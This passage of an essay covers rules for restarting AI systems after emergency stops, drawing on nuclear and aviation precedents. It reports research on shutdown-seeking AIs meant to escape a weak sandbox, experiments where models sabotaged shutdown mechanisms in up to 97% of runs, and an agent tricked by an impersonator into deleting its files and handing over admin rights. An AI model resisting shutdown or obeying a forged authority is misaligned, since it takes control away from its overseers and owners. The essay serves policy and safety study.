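In July 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required every plant to describe how it would analyse unplanned shutdowns and decide when it was safe to restart. It did this after operators at Salem restarted a reactor without noticing that its automatic shutdown had failed. Plants also needed equipment to record and display enough data to diagnose the cause of a shutdown before restarting, and to check that the safety equipment had worked. After maintenance on the shutdown system, plants had to show that its parts worked before returning them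 to service.

Aviation regulators leave less of the decision to the operator. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the US regulator grounded the Boeing 787 until airlines had modified the battery system by an approved method. Under both this order and the 737 MAX grounding, planes could return once the required fixes were in place. Perez points out that neither order set a return date or required the accident investigation to finish first.

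AI has no comparable rule. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI and found none that specifies who may authorise a stopped system's return or on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then have to verify this, for example by an audit or inspection. These steps would help investigators, but the bill sets no conditions for restarting and no time limit on the order.

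Lu gives the most detailed technical procedure. During normal operation, the test environment records every task an agent starts, delegates or schedules. A shutdown controller uses these records to cancel the tasks and revoke access, and an independent program checks that nothing is still running. Before a restart, people check the system's configuration and review any saved instructions or shared memory that it will reuse, since these could lead the restarted agent to resume what it was doing. If the records are incomplete, staff may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping everything.

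Fable 5 came back through an improvised version of this process. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports a US government testing centre reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government's approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

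An outside test and a staged return are both sensible. But neither side had a published standard for how much evidence would be enough to end the suspension, so customers could not tell whether it would last days or months. A drawback of the fix is that the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often.

### Who has to prove what

Normally, someone who wants to stop a lawful activity has to justify stopping it. After an emergency stop, a restart rule can reverse this burden by making the operator show that the system is safe. There are good reasons to do so. The alarm is evidence of danger, the operator holds most of the data, and people who want to resume work tend to accept a convenient explanation.

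But nobody can prove that an AI system is completely safe, so an official could keep one switched off by always asking for more evidence. A broad stop can also hurt operators who have done nothing wrong. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government halted deep-water drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government issued a new order that had the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

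The stopping formula can help decide how much evidence to require before a restart. Suppose each day offline does 1 unit of harm, and restarting with a hidden flaw would do 180. Another day of investigation is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 180 chance of finding a flaw that the operator can fix. If restarting with the flaw would do 18,000 units of harm, any chance above 1 in 18,000 is enough, so investigators should keep looking much longer. By the same reasoning, an operator who traces a false alarm to a broken sensor should need much less evidence to restart than one whose agents have attacked another company.

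Perez wants official stop orders to expire after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are necessary. That would prevent a mistaken order from lasting for years, but it could also release a dangerous system because an office missed a deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite risk, since officials' silence counts as a refusal when a company asks them to reconsider. It might be better to state the restart conditions in the original order and make the operator prove it has met them. If officials didn't answer by a fixed date, the case would go straight to a court while the system stayed off.

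### An AI that wants to be switched off

Researchers have also tried to design AI systems that cooperate with their own shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the main goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that any AI capable enough to worry its developers could break out and reach an off switch. A less capable AI couldn't reach the switch, so it would do its work instead. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible.

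Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers would never create a dangerous AI this way if four assumptions hold:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, a lower set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI immediately escapes and switches itself off.
4. Developers then stop building stronger systems.

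The second assumption fails if abilities jump suddenly from one model to the next. The fourth assumption is a restart rule. If developers respond to a shutdown by making the inner sandbox harder to escape and trying again, they defeat the purpose of the safety valve. Conitzer accepts that restarting might make sense after developers have studied what happened, but expects them to be tempted to take larger risks because of competition. Customers could also come to depend on an AI that then suddenly works out how to switch itself off.

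In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a different goal, an AI that works effectively but neither blocks its shutdown nor tries to cause it. According to Perez, they prove that an ordinary scoring system cannot guarantee obedience. If ignoring a stop order loses 1,000 points, the AI still gains by ignoring it to complete a task worth 1,001. The order therefore has to outrank every task, whatever its score.

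In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown still needs substantial further assumptions and evidence, and that the proposed technical solutions greatly reduce performance. This is a reason to rely first on controls outside the model, such as revoking its credentials, because they don't require changing its goals.

### Drills and records

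A drill can show whether people will use a stop and whether the system will shut down when they do. After the man caught in an escalator near Boston died, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the stop button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone pressed the button within about two minutes, while the earlier victim had waited more than twenty. One case does little to prove that the campaign helped.

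For AI agents, *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a drill that is easy to run. The drill inserts a stop request at a chosen point in a recording of an agent's work and checks whether the agent stops, postpones, refuses or asks to verify the operator's digital signature. Developers still need to separately test the equipment that would stop an agent that refuses. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models, trying to finish a task, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

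Agents can also obey the wrong person. In another case Perez describes, a stranger copied the display name of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Drills should therefore include forged stop orders. They should also measure the time from the alarm to independent confirmation that everything has stopped. A stop that fails about one time in seven could still work in 20 drills in a row, so a company can't rely on an annual drill.

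Staff should log every override, including who made it, what they saw, why they acted and whether they turned out to be right. A company using the default stop in the example needs to know whether its reviewers dismiss more than 19% of real alerts. With four real alerts a year, finding out could take many years, so the company should mix in realistic test alerts without telling the reviewers which are tests.

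### A checklist for designers and auditors

1. List everything the system can start or control, and define a state in which people can safely leave it.
2. Estimate how fast harm would grow, how often alarms are false and what a false stop would cost. Use these figures to choose between an immediate stop and a timed veto.
3. Decide what happens if nobody responds, including at night.
4. Make it easy to stop early and hard to cancel a justified stop. Keep the controls and records out of the system's reach.
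5. Name any outside body that can order a stop, and arrange a way to verify its orders.
6. Prepare a fallback and test it with the customers who would need it most.
7. After a stop, save the evidence and have someone independent confirm that nothing is still running.
8. Before the first emergency, write down who can approve a restart, what evidence they need and when they must answer.
9. Run drills with test alerts and forged orders, and repeat them whenever the system or its stop changes.
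10. Review every override, including those that ended well.
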